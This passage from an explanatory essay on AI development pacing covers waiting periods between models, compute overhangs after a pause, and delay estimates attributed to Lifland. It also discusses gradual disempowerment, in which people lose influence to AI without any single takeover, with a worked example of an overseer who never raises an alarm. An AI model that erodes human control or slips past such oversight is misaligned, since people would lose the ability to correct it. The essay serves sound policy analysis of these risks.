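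Amodei's waiting period would lengthen the time available whether or not an alarm sounds. Barak's training times halve from 8 months to 4 to 2, so they add up to no more than 16 months, however many models follow. If developers had to wait two months before using each model to help build the next, the nine waits between ten models would add 18 months, and researchers would have at least two months to study each model. The rule would not limit how much more capable each model is than the last.

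### A smooth route to a bad end

"Continuity does not imply safety," Kulveit writes. He imagines a world in which developers align each human-level system almost perfectly, yet people end up powerless and have no idea what is going on. He also imagines aligned AI filling the universe with things of little worth because it faithfully serves the confused moral values of the early twenty-first century.

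Kulveit and several colleagues developed the first of these worries in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose influence without any single AI seizing power. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose reasons to respond to human wishes, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to resist losing it in others. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.

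Suppose that people make all important decisions today and each year hand over to AI systems 5 per cent of the decisions they still make. They still make 51 per cent after 13 years and 49 per cent after 14. If they can reverse the process only while they hold a majority, they lose that ability in the 14th year, although the rate of handover is the same as in every other year. An overseer watching for the handover to speed up would never raise an alarm, because people hand over a smaller share of the total each year.

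One answer is that people with well-aligned AI advisers would see the danger and use their remaining power to stop it. That seems plausible if they can act together. The paper's argument is strongest where they cannot, because a firm or country that refuses to let AI make its decisions may fall behind others that allow it, much as a laboratory does when it slows development alone.

A slower pace would give people longer to notice, but it might only delay the same end. Altman and Brockman's ceiling addresses this more directly than a speed limit. They write that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Someone can also want a smooth path for quite different reasons. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

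### Delay followed by a jump

Some people oppose a pause because they expect it to make later progress more sudden. While companies aren't training models, chips become cheaper and researchers think of better methods, and whoever resumes first can use all of these gains at once. Researchers call such a reserve of unused computing power an overhang. Altman argued in 2023 that building AGI sooner would probably make takeoff slower because less computing power would have built up. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume in a worse position.

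Suppose the resources for training double every six months, a company trains a new model after each doubling, and a model's score on a deception test can rise by up to 5 points per doubling. If the company trains nothing for two years while resources keep growing, its next model can be four doublings ahead of the last and score up to 20 points higher. By AI Impacts' measure this would be a jump of zero years, but testers would have missed the chance to study three models in between.

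But the company does not have to use everything at once. It could resume with one extra doubling, test the result and continue, building all the models it would have built without the pause. Competition might lead it to skip some of those models, so a pause needs a rule for how to resume as well as when. Pachocki's successive limits could be that rule. Governments could also limit the reserve, for instance by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which Lifland favours. If researchers learned enough about safety during the two years, a larger step might be less dangerous than the small ones would have been earlier.

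How much a delay stores up depends on what continues in the meantime. Lifland's model of AI progress gives these median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research, or to dangerous abilities |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one main training run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months |

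The first row is about dangerous abilities, and the others are about automated research. Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are very uncertain and thinks the first figure is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, a company that gives up 42 days of training delays dangerous systems by only two or three days, because its researchers keep improving their methods and the later run benefits from them. A waiting period does better in the model because it keeps each new system from speeding up that research.
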